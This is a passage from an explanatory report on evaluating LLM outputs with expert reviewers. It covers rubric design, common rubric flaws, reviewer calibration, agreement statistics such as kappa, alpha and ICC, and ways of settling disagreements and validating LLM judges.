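| Average | 3.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If lawyer A marked one model and lawyer B marked another, and both models gave exactly these answers, the models' scores would differ by 1.7 points under the labels but would be equal under the anchors.

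The anchors describe the answer, not the tenant, so they also let the lawyers score "Two months" without knowing where the tenant lives. But a 3 doesn't show whether this tenant got the right advice, so the charity needs a separate criterion for that. Anchors also don't make up for outdated knowledge, since two lawyers who hadn't heard about the new rule would both give the third answer a 4.

### Scales, checklists and overall scores

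*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, lists holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics, the last of which consist only of yes-or-no questions. An overall score is quick to give but hard to act on, since a 3 could mean that the answer is accurate but unreadable, or clear but out of date.

Yes-or-no questions leave less room for interpretation. The charity could ask whether an answer states a current period, names the country and gives a date, with one point for each. But the outdated answer "In England, one month" would then get one point, the same as the current answer "Two months", and would score higher if it included any date. The anchored scale avoids this because an answer with an outdated period can't score above 2, whatever else it contains. A checklist can avoid it too if the other points count only when the period is current.

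A scale gives raters more ways to disagree than a yes-or-no question does. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge matched 87% of the reference labels on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four ordered scales for the same chatbot conversations, covering qualities such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact reference score only 38–58% of the time but was within one step 85–93% of the time. This comparison doesn't show which format is better, because it includes only one yes-or-no question and the scales rated different qualities.

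Exact agreement treats a 3 against a 4 as badly as a 1 against a 5. For ordered scales, researchers therefore often use a weighted version of kappa:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement between scores i and j has the weight

w = (i − j)² / (U − L)²

where U and L are the highest and lowest possible scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of one step has a weight of 1/16 and a difference of four steps has a weight of 1. This suits a team that wants to compare average scores. If a score of 2 or lower triggers a review, though, the difference between a 2 and a 3 matters as much as the difference between a 1 and a 5, and weighted kappa barely registers it.

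### Rating whole answers or single sentences

A long answer can contain both good and bad advice, so some teams have experts rate it sentence by sentence. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with rating whole answers. It used 100 questions from real patients, each with one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians rated the answers in both ways, three per answer. For sentence-level ratings, they saw the whole answer but rated up to six highlighted sentences.

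The physicians used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". Bologna and colleagues reduced it to three points for the analysis and combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. A single incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant, and one sentence about risks was enough for it to count as communicating risks.

| Agreement between physicians (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into one verdict |
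|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Relevance depends on how the parts of an answer fit together, so it makes sense that physicians agreed less about it when they looked at one sentence at a time. How well an answer communicates risks is even harder to rate, because the physicians have to notice what the answer leaves out. Bologna and colleagues suggest a checklist of risks for this.

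The result for correctness looks better than it may be. Randolph's kappa assumes that two raters choosing between two verdicts would agree half the time by chance, however lopsided their verdicts are. In the sentence-level ratings, the average correctness score was between 0.93 and 0.99 for all three sources of answers. If that means that about 97% of answers passed, two physicians who gave out verdicts at random in the same proportion would agree on

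0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94% of answers

Their Randolph's kappa would be (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.88, as in the table. The high agreement may therefore show only that the physicians rarely found a fault, not that they found the same ones.

The rating method also changed which answers looked best. The physicians' own answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked these answers down for being short, and that sentence-level rating removed this bias. But a short answer can omit something important even if every sentence in it is true, and sentence-level ratings would miss that.

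Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences instead of six would take about half as long, and the resulting scores correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those from six. This could save a lot of time when a team compares models, but it would be a poor way to approve a single answer. If one sentence out of eight contains a wrong dose, a random sample of three will include it only 37.5% of the time.

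### Tying scores to quotations

A reviewer who gives a 3 can also quote the words that justify it, so a colleague can check the score without rereading the whole output. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a system for LLM judges that works this way in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. An LLM turns a rubric into a checklist with rules for the evidence each item needs. The software then locks the checklist so the judge uses the same wording for every text.

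For each item, the judge gives 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which the software checks against the text. The score for a quality is the share of possible points earned, converted to the rubric's scale. For example, four items with 2, 2, 2 and 0 points earn 6 out of 8, or 75%, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, a statistical model trained on 200 human-scored texts uses the judge's results to predict the scores people would give.

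With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the system's weighted kappa with human scores on a set of student essays was 0.71. Asking the same model for an overall score gave a kappa of 0.46, or 0.54 after a similar statistical correction, so the correction alone doesn't explain the improvement. The advantage was less consistent on summaries, where simpler methods did better with both Llama judges.

Removing the evidence requirement lowered weighted kappa by 0.02 to 0.05 on all four datasets, though each drop is small compared with its margin of error. Removing the lock lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.07. Hong and colleagues tested only LLM judges, so the benefit for human reviewers is uncertain.

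A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the text. The expert still has to judge whether they justify the score. Experts also can't quote information that is missing. To justify a 3 for the answer "Two months", the lawyer can quote those words but has to note that the answer names no country.

### Do the anchors themselves help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of behavioural anchors. Bologna and colleagues gave the physicians detailed definitions and examples for both rating methods. Hong and colleagues removed whole stages of their system, not just the score descriptions. Rao and Callison-Burch encourage developers to use clear behavioural anchors, but they offer this as design advice.

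Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, show a scale for short-story complexity on which a 3 means that a story "has some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas". To improve such scales, they had an LLM rate texts that people had already rated and explain its reasoning. They kept the reasoning that led to the same score as the human rating, extracted typical criticisms for each score, and had an LLM use these to write fuller descriptions. On the new scale, a 3 means that a story introduces several elements but doesn't develop or connect them well.

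This resembles the first steps of Smith and Kendall's method, except that an LLM supplies the examples and no second group reassigns them. The new description is more specific, but two readers could still disagree about whether a story develops its elements.

LLM raters agreed more with people and with each other when they used the rewritten guidelines. But the rewriting also added step-by-step instructions, so the improvement may not be due to the new descriptions. Zhang and colleagues say that clearer guidelines might help human raters too, but they didn't test this.

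A team could test anchors directly by randomly assigning experts to two groups that rate the same LLM outputs on the same dimensions. One group would see labels like "fairly accurate" and the other would see anchors. The dimensions should be the same because, if Schwab and colleagues are right, choosing good dimensions could account for most of the benefit.

### How rubrics fail

Reviewers can apply a flawed rubric very consistently and still get misleading scores. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight types of flaw. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics in four rounds and revised the list after each round. The examples below, for the tenant's question, are invented.

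| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Value-laden words without an explanation | "The answer is clear and professional" |
| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements | "Gives the right period and explains how to contest the increase" |
| Ungrounded | Reviewers lack what they need to check a fact | "The period is correct", with no source |
| Misaligned or rigid | The item tests the wrong thing or is too strict | "Cites the section of the statute" |
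| Missing criteria | No item covers an important requirement | Nothing about the country |
| Hackable | Padding earns points | One point for every law mentioned |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get similar scores | "Mentions rent" |
| Redundant | Several items reward the same thing | "Easy to read" and "clearly written" |

Annotators don't always agree on these labels either. In a final check, their average kappa was 0.64, with the lowest agreement on non-atomic rubrics, at 0.54.

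Experts also write rubrics with these flaws. Human-written rubrics had subjective wording less often than software-written ones (53% versus 87%), but they were more often misaligned or too rigid (63% versus 20%). These percentages are rough, since they are consistent with samples of only 19 and 30 rubrics. An LLM judge was also more likely to disagree with a person's preference when the rubric had more flaws, but the correlation was weak (0.16).

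An LLM can't reliably replace an expert in finding these flaws. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.86 for detecting subjective wording, but about 73% of the rubrics counted in those percentages had this flaw, and calling every rubric subjective would score about 0.85 on such a set. GPT-5.2's F1 score for detecting hackable rubrics was zero.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found a similar problem when they applied the list to HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Five LLMs checked the criteria, and each classed between 11% and 30% of them as non-atomic. The LLMs agreed little about which criteria had flaws, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the type of flaw. In 89% of the conversations, most of the LLMs judged that the rubric lacked a necessary criterion. Physicians did not confirm these judgments, but missing criteria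 would help explain why planted medical errors often leave a HealthBench score unchanged.

Dixit and Hosseini then measured how much combined criteria affect scores. They split each one into separate items, shared the points equally, and had the same LLM grade the same answers again. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and has three parts, and an answer meets one of them:

| Wording | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
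|---|---|---|
| "At least one of the following" | 6 | 2 |
| "All of the following" | 0 | 2 |

The scores changed as expected from this example. In conversations with such criteria, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the average score by 8 to 16 percentage points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised it by 19 points. When the researchers split both kinds and compared six models across the whole benchmark, scores usually fell by 1 to 3 points and the models' ranking stayed the same. On a mental health benchmark, scores mostly rose slightly, because more than half of its "at least one of" criteria were penalties.

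Combined criteria may therefore be a minor concern for a team that only wants to rank models, but a team that flags individual outputs should worry about them, since a drop from 6 to 2 can easily move an output below the pass mark.

Splitting a criterion isn't always an improvement. If a tenant needs the name of one advice service, an answer that gives one may be as good as an answer that gives three. If a prescription needs the right drug, dose and frequency, getting two right shouldn't earn two thirds of the points. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the original wording may be what the physicians intended. An expert should decide whether to split each criterion and write down the reason.

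### When reviewers change their standards

The writers of even a careful rubric won't anticipate every output. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria occur to them only after they see a particular kind of output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift.

The charity's scale has a gap of this kind. A model might sensibly reply, "That depends on where you live. Which country is the flat in?" None of the five anchors covers this reply, because they all assume that the answer states a period. The lawyers considered a suitable example when they built the scale, but dropped it because they couldn't agree which dimension it belonged to. Smith and Kendall's third step removes ambiguous examples even when they are important, so the team should keep a list of the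 dropped ones and check whether any need a criterion of their own.

Suppose the lawyers mark 100 answers before they notice the gap and 100 afterwards. In each set, 15 answers ask for the country and the other 85 average 3 points. In the first set, the lawyers give those 15 answers a 1 because they contain no period. They then add an anchor that gives such answers a 5.

| | First 100 answers | Second 100 answers |
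|---|---|---|
| 15 answers that ask for the country | 1 each | 5 each |
| Average of the other 85 | 3 | 3 |
| Overall average | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The model seems to have improved by 0.6 points, although its answers are no better. If one model had written the first half of the answers and another the second half, the second model would score higher for the same reason. The lawyers therefore have to rescore the earlier cases that the new anchor affects.

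Here that means only 15 answers, if the lawyers can find them. Quotations and short reasons make them easier to find, because the team can search for scores of 1 with the note "no period given". If the lawyers had redefined "current", they would have to recheck every answer that states a period. The team should also record the rubric version with each score, so that nobody averages scores from different versions by mistake.

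The list of rubric flaws has changed in this way too. In a revised version, Qi and colleagues split "misaligned or rigid" into two types, dropped "low signal" and added a type for badly chosen point weights. An old label of "misaligned or rigid" doesn't show which of the two new types applies, so someone would have to reread the rubric. "Low signal" had the highest agreement of the eight original types (kappa 0.86), so annotator agreement evidently wasn't the only reason to keep a category.

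A locked rubric can still change between rounds of review. The team can use one version for a whole batch, collect the cases that don't fit, and then revise it. The team should test the new version on outputs the reviewers haven't seen, because new anchors may fit only the cases that prompted them.

Any LLM judge that uses the rubric has to run again with the new wording. If the team set a confidence threshold using the old expert scores, it also has to set a new one, because the old threshold limits disagreement with a standard the experts no longer apply.

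## How are reviewers calibrated, and how are their disagreements settled?

Two experts can read the same rubric differently. Calibration means training and checking reviewers so that they apply the same standard. It can't prevent every disagreement, so a team also needs a way to settle the rest.

### A calibration round

Suppose four housing lawyers are about to review answers for the charity. Each first marks the same 40 answers alone, as pass or fail, with a reason. They then meet to compare reasons for the answers they disagree on. Two failed "In England, two months" because it leaves out the exception for notices served before May 2026, and two passed it. All four know the exception, so they disagree only about what the criterion requires. They amend the guidance to say that an answer must mention the exception if the tenant has already received a notice. They then mark 40 new answers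 alone, because marking the old ones again would mostly test whether they remember the meeting.

The verdicts alone wouldn't have shown the lawyers what to change. If two of them had never heard of the exception, they would have needed the statute, but if they had only read too quickly, the guidance wouldn't have needed changing.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure for 631 written answers by German students of economics and medicine. Before the main rating, the raters heard an explanation of the tasks and criteria, did a trial rating and discussed where their ratings had differed.

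Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for software teams, recommends using 30 to 50 cases per round and having the experts revise the rubric and try again if kappa is below 0.61. But kappa is very uncertain with so few cases. With 40 cases, about half of which pass, a measured value of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.36 to 0.86. A team that repeats rounds until it reaches 0.61 may therefore get there by chance. The professionals who marked answers for PRBench, with a kappa of 0.589, would have fallen short of this threshold. It is more informative to check whether the remaining disagreements share a reason.

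The guide also suggests saving time by having experts correct labels proposed by an LLM. In a calibration round, this could make reviewers seem to agree more than they do, because they tend to adopt the labels they see.

### Teaching a shared standard

The four lawyers worked out their standard by discussion, whereas in *frame-of-reference training*, which psychologists developed for people who rate job performance, the standard is set beforehand. A trainer explains each dimension and describes good and bad performance on it. The trainees rate a practice case and compare their scores. The trainer then tells them the right score for each dimension and explains why it is right. The training can take less than an hour.

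*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed the early research on frame-of-reference training and three other kinds of rater training. Of those three, one warns raters about typical errors, such as leniency or letting one good quality influence all the scores (the halo effect). Another teaches them the dimensions they will rate, and the third teaches them to observe behaviour more carefully. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review with more than four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

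However, some measures of accuracy improved more than others. Borman's differential accuracy, which was among those that improved most, is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the target scores on each dimension. If three answers deserve a 2, a 3 and a 5, and a lawyer gives them a 1, a 2 and a 4, the correlation is perfect even though every score is a point too low. An improvement on this measure therefore shows that raters have become better at telling good work from bad, but not that they have become equally strict. The benefit could be smaller for a team that uses a fixed cutoff, such as sending every answer with a score of 2 or lower to review.

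McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested each part of the training in *Rater training* separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Teaching the standard increased agreement among raters but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice ratings did improve their accuracy, especially when they received feedback.

Reviewers can become more consistent without becoming more correct, for instance if they all learn from the same outdated guide. Feedback helps only if the target scores are right. In this research, those scores usually come from experienced raters who rate alone and then agree on a result. For some LLM outputs, a team can do better by taking the target from a statute or a dosing table.

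The training doesn't always work, either. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. A trial this small can easily miss a moderate benefit, but the result is a useful warning because the raters were experts, as reviewers of medical outputs would be. None of these studies tested people who rate LLM outputs, so a team that tries the training should compare reviewers' accuracy before and after it.

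### Known answers in the queue

Reviewers who start with the same standard can drift from it as they get tired or used to a certain kind of output. To detect this, a team can mix cases with known answers into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. For example, it could take a sound answer about a children's medicine, change the dose to a wrong one and see whether the pharmacist still notices.

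Detecting drift takes a fair number of such cases. Suppose a careful reviewer gets 95% of them right, and the team looks into any reviewer who gets at least 4 out of 20 wrong. A careful reviewer has only a 1.6% chance of making that many mistakes. If a reviewer's accuracy has dropped to 80%, the chance is 59%, so the check misses the problem about two times in five. Lowering the threshold to 3 mistakes would catch 79% of such reviewers but would also flag 7.5% of the careful ones.

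The known cases should include both good and faulty outputs. If all of them are faulty, a reviewer who fails every output gets a perfect score. The team also has to retire a case when the law or guideline behind it changes, because otherwise an up-to-date reviewer would be marked wrong. Cases on which experts reasonably disagree are unsuitable, since they test whether reviewers share the opinion of whoever chose the answer.

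If a team has only one expert, Chrome for Developers recommends having that person label a random 10% of the cases again a week later, without seeing the first verdicts. With 50 cases, that is only five. Relabeling tests only consistency, as do rerunning an LLM judge and measuring agreement between colleagues. If all four lawyers gradually become more lenient, they may agree as often as before, but they will pass more of the answers known to be faulty.

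### Which statistic answers which question

| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Do two reviewers give the same verdicts? | Cohen's kappa |
| Do several reviewers agree, even if some skipped some outputs? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Do numerical scores depend on the output or on who marked it? | Intraclass correlation |
| How much stricter is one reviewer than another? | Severity adjustment |
| Are the verdicts right? | Share of known answers correct |

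Krippendorff's alpha suits review teams because busy experts rarely all mark the same outputs. The students' answers had between two and five raters each, which is one reason Baumartz and colleagues could use alpha but not ordinary Cohen's kappa for the whole group. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In this invented example, three reviewers have marked five outputs, with some gaps:

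| Output | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | – |
| 3 | Fail | – | Fail |
| 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | – | Fail | Fail |

Reviewers disagree only on output 4. It has 3 of the 12 verdicts, and two of its three pairs of reviewers disagree, so D_o is 3/12 × 2/3, or about 0.17. There are 7 passes and 5 fails overall. Two verdicts drawn at random from the 12 would differ with probability 2 × 7/12 × 5/11, so D_e is about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.17/0.53, or about 0.69. An output with only one verdict would not count because there is nothing to compare it with. For numerical scores, alpha can weight large differences more heavily than small ones.

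The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs:

ICC = output variance / (output variance + reviewer variance + remaining variance)

Suppose one reviewer gives five answers 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and another gives the same answers 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The variance between answers is 250, the variance between reviewers is 50 and there is no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation is 250/300, or 0.83. A second version of the statistic leaves out the reviewer variance and gives 1, because the two reviewers' scores differ by the same 10 points on every answer. That version is fine for ranking answers that both have marked. But if the pass mark is 60, the first reviewer passes four answers and the second passes three, so the team needs the version that includes reviewer variance. Reports should state which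 version they use, and whether it applies to one reviewer's scores or to an average of several, which is more reliable.

A severity adjustment corrects scores for strict and lenient reviewers. Suppose lawyers A and B both mark the same 20 answers, and A's average is 3.4 while B's is 2.8. A also marks a set of answers from one model and gives them an average of 3.6, while B marks a set from another model and gives them an average of 3.2. B is 0.6 points stricter, so the second model's average would be about 3.8 on A's scale, which is higher than the first model's. The adjustment depends on the 20 shared answers, because without them the difference in scores could come from either the lawyers or the models.

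For pass/fail verdicts, statisticians can extend the Rasch model, which already allows for a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty z, with a term s for the reviewer's strictness:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z − s))

If θ and z are equal, a reviewer with s = 0 passes half of the outputs and a reviewer with s = 1 passes 27%. This model is a simple case of the *many-facet Rasch model*. Baumartz and colleagues note that other researchers have used the many-facet model to compare LLMs with human essay raters.

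Adjusting for a reviewer's strictness assumes that the reviewer is equally strict about everything, so it can't correct for a lawyer who is strict about missing dates but lenient about wrong ones. It also helps little if reviewers hardly differ in strictness. In HealthBench, differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, so it would have left most of the disagreement in place.

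### When nearly every output passes

Kappa can be very low even if two reviewers give the same verdict nine times out of ten. In both columns of this invented example, they disagree on 10 of 100 outputs, and each of them is the stricter one in five of those cases:

| | Half the outputs are faulty | Nearly all are good |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 89 |
| Both fail | 45 | 1 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
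| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the second column each reviewer passes 94% of the outputs, which leaves little room to do better than chance.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria to Japanese medicine. An LLM drafted the changes, and a physician chose or revised them. Two other physicians then approved each criterion or asked for a correction. They agreed on 93.7% of the criteria, but kappa was close to zero. This is because they approved about 97% of the criteria on average, which gives a chance agreement of around 93.5%.

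Hisada and colleagues treat the high agreement as a sign that the criteria were good, not that the physicians were reliable reviewers. That seems right, but the low kappa reflects how rarely the physicians flagged the same criteria. At least one physician asked for a correction to 65 of the 1,020 criteria both had checked, and the published counts imply that both did so for at most three of these. One physician alone would have found only about half of the 65, and a third physician might well have found more. Similarly, the reviewers in the second column of the table each failed six outputs but agreed on only one of those failures. Most outputs are fine, but a "pass" from one of these reviewers is weak evidence that an output has no fault.

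It therefore makes sense to calibrate reviewers on a mix of good, faulty and borderline outputs. A random sample of mostly good ones would give little evidence of whether reviewers recognise the same faults. But the kappa from the mixed set doesn't apply to the everyday queue, where faults are rarer, so the team should report the number of passes and fails with it.

### Vote, senior expert or discussion

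When reviewers still disagree, a majority vote is the simplest way to settle the verdict, and Chrome for Developers recommends it for teams with three or more experts. Three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time will reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. For pass/fail verdicts, the third reviewer only needs to see cases where the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. If two physicians disagree on a quarter of 1,000 outputs, the team needs 2,250 reviews instead of 3,000.

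A vote doesn't take reviewers' reasons into account, though. If one pharmacist notices that a dose is too high for a child and two others overlook the child's age, the two outvote the one who is right. A discussion would probably prevent this, since the first pharmacist could simply point out the age. Krause and colleagues (2018) compared voting and discussion directly in an earlier study, using photographs of the retina that doctors grade for diabetic damage. They had specialists settle their disagreements by discussion, then used the settled grades to measure the errors of individual graders and of majority votes.

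Discussion takes several experts' time at once, and the most senior or confident person may prevail without having the best argument. Written reasons make this outcome less likely, especially if reviewers record them before meeting and the group reads them without names. If the group can't name the fact or rubric line that decided the case, it has probably compromised rather than resolved the dispute.

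A senior adjudicator can decide faster than a group and may apply the same standard to every case, but any personal bias affects every disputed verdict. An adjudicator who sees who gave each verdict may also side with the more respected colleague. It is better to show the case with the two reasons in random order and without names. For a sample of cases, the adjudicator can also give a verdict before seeing the reasons.

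In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians independently decided whether an LLM's response met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items where both had seen the same wording, with a kappa of 0.512. A group centred on the project's physician co-authors settled the remaining disputes, about 220, in what the researchers call a meta-review.

The final verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.858 with one set of physicians' verdicts and 0.898 with the other. Since responses met about half of the criteria, these values should be close to simple agreement, which suggests that the group overruled the first set on about 14% of the items and the second on about 10%. That adds up to 24%, almost exactly the share of items in dispute, so the group, which looked mainly at disagreements, must rarely have changed a verdict on which both physicians agreed. If both physicians had overlooked the same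 wrong dose, the mistake would have become part of the final verdicts.

A team can look for shared mistakes by sending adjudicators a random sample of the agreed cases along with the disputed ones, without telling them which are which. It would also help to choose adjudicators who haven't already reviewed the cases. In JHealthBench-L, one of the eight physicians who worked on the cases also took part in the meta-review.

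### Comparing a judge with settled verdicts

Settled verdicts can make an automated judge look better than the experts. Hisada and colleagues compared nine LLM graders with the final verdicts, and all nine did better than the physicians had done with each other:

| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician with another | 0.756 |
| Weakest LLM grader with the final verdicts | 0.795 |
| Best LLM grader with the final verdicts | 0.851 |
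| Physicians' first verdicts with the final verdicts | 0.858 and 0.898 |

The first row is a poor benchmark for the next two because disagreeing with a mistaken physician lowers the measured agreement between physicians but raises a grader's agreement with the final verdict once the group has corrected the mistake. Measured against the same final verdicts, the physicians did slightly better than the best grader, but this comparison favors the physicians because their own verdicts became final whenever they agreed with each other. The best test would be to have another physician, who took no part in the review or adjudication, mark the same items and to compare that physician's results with the grader's.

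Baumartz and colleagues avoided this problem by not merging the ratings. They replaced one human rater at a time with an LLM and checked whether agreement within the group fell. With the best combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or rose for 91 of 103 criteria. Because they chose the best of many combinations, the result may be slightly inflated. They stress that this kind of test measures how well an LLM agrees with the raters, not whether it is correct.

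### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, a tenant might ask whether to challenge a rent increase, and the model might explain the procedure but add that a challenge could sour relations with the landlord. One lawyer might find the warning helpful while another thinks it discourages tenants from using their rights, even though both know the law, have read the answer carefully and can see the other's point. A majority vote among five lawyers would produce a verdict, but it would mostly depend on which five were chosen.

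Forcing reviewers to choose a single score can even make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose both lawyers consider a 3 and a 4 equally defensible. If the form accepts only one score, one may enter a 3 and the other a 4.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) examined LLM judges, assuming that a case may have no single correct rating, or that one person may consider several ratings correct. According to Baumartz and colleagues' summary, the judges differed from each other and from the human annotators.

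An invented example shows how this can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Of 100 outputs, 60 have one defensible verdict. On the other 40, experts would accept either a pass or a fail, but when the form forces them to choose, they fail 30 and pass 10. Judge X is right on 50 of the clear cases and fails all the open ones, while Judge Y is right on 57 and passes all the open ones.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
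|---|---|---|
| Matches the experts' forced choice | 80 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Gives a defensible verdict | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Right on the clear cases | 50 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

If the team relies on the forced choices, it will pick judge X, even though judge X makes 10 mistakes that no expert would defend and judge Y makes 3. Judge X scores higher only because, like the experts, it tends to fail outputs when in doubt.

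To avoid this, the form can ask reviewers to tick every verdict they would accept and give a reason for each. The team should keep each reviewer's set separate and include a verdict in the final set only if reviewers still support it after seeing each other's reasons. Simply combining the sets would let in mistakes, such as a "pass" from one pharmacist for an overdose that two others failed.

Reviewers could also tick both boxes to avoid a difficult decision. If they did this for every output, any judge would score 100%. A team should therefore report how many cases have more than one acceptable verdict, and report the judge's accuracy on the clear cases separately, as in the last row of the table. When reviewers don't have enough information, they should still use "cannot be decided from this material". A case has several defensible verdicts only if the experts have everything they need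 and still accept more than one.

A hospital must either release a summary or withhold it, so it may also need a rule for cases where reviewers still disagree, such as withholding any output that a reviewer considers unsafe. The record should keep that decision separate from the reviewers' verdicts. Otherwise, a developer might later use the decision to train the automated judge to fail every output of that kind.

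The same distinction matters for rating scales. If experts accept either a 3 or a 4, the team can count both scores as correct and measure how far any other score from the judge is from the nearer of the two. A judge that gives a 2 is then off by one point, even if an expert would have chosen 4.

### From the final verdict to a repair

A final verdict is most useful if the team then corrects whatever caused the flag. The team can correct a wrong output or an outdated reference without changing the rubric or the judge's instructions.

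Disputes sometimes show that the rubric itself is wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during their quality checks came from the original HealthBench criteria, not from the translation. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do while waiting for an ambulance, although that is good advice, so the group changed it to add 8 points. In a case about an antidepressant, one criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the patient split or skip doses, while another deducted 10 for recommending such changes without a psychiatrist's advice. The researchers blame such contradictions on combining several physicians' criteria without reconciling them. More reviewer training wouldn't have helped, because applying both criteria correctly would have meant adding and deducting points for the same sentence.

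Correcting a criterion can greatly change the score of an individual answer. In another case, about chest pain, the translated rubric required the model to give Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses from 18 models met that criterion. After the physicians replaced the numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 did. With all the corrections to that case's rubric, the score of one response by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Across the whole benchmark, however, the average score rose by only 0.027 and the models' ranking changed little, so a team that watched only the averages would hardly have noticed the faults.

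After correcting a rubric, a team has to rerun the judge, and some verdicts will change even on criteria that were not corrected. Hisada and colleagues had their judge mark the same responses under both versions of their rubric. It changed 17.7% of its verdicts on reworded criteria and 7.3% on criteria whose wording and points stayed the same. A team should therefore rerun some unchanged criteria for comparison when measuring the effect of a correction.

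If the judge misread a sound rubric, the team can change the judge's prompt or add some of the settled cases as examples. It then has to test the judge on other cases, because results on the cases used to correct it will overstate its accuracy. Chrome for Developers suggests a final test on 15 to 20 new cases. That is enough to catch a badly broken judge but not to show that one is reliable, because even a perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with an error rate of almost 14%. The guide also advises rechecking the judge against expert labels whenever the underlying model changes.

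Settled cases with one clear answer can be added to the known cases used to check reviewers, along with the source and date of each answer.
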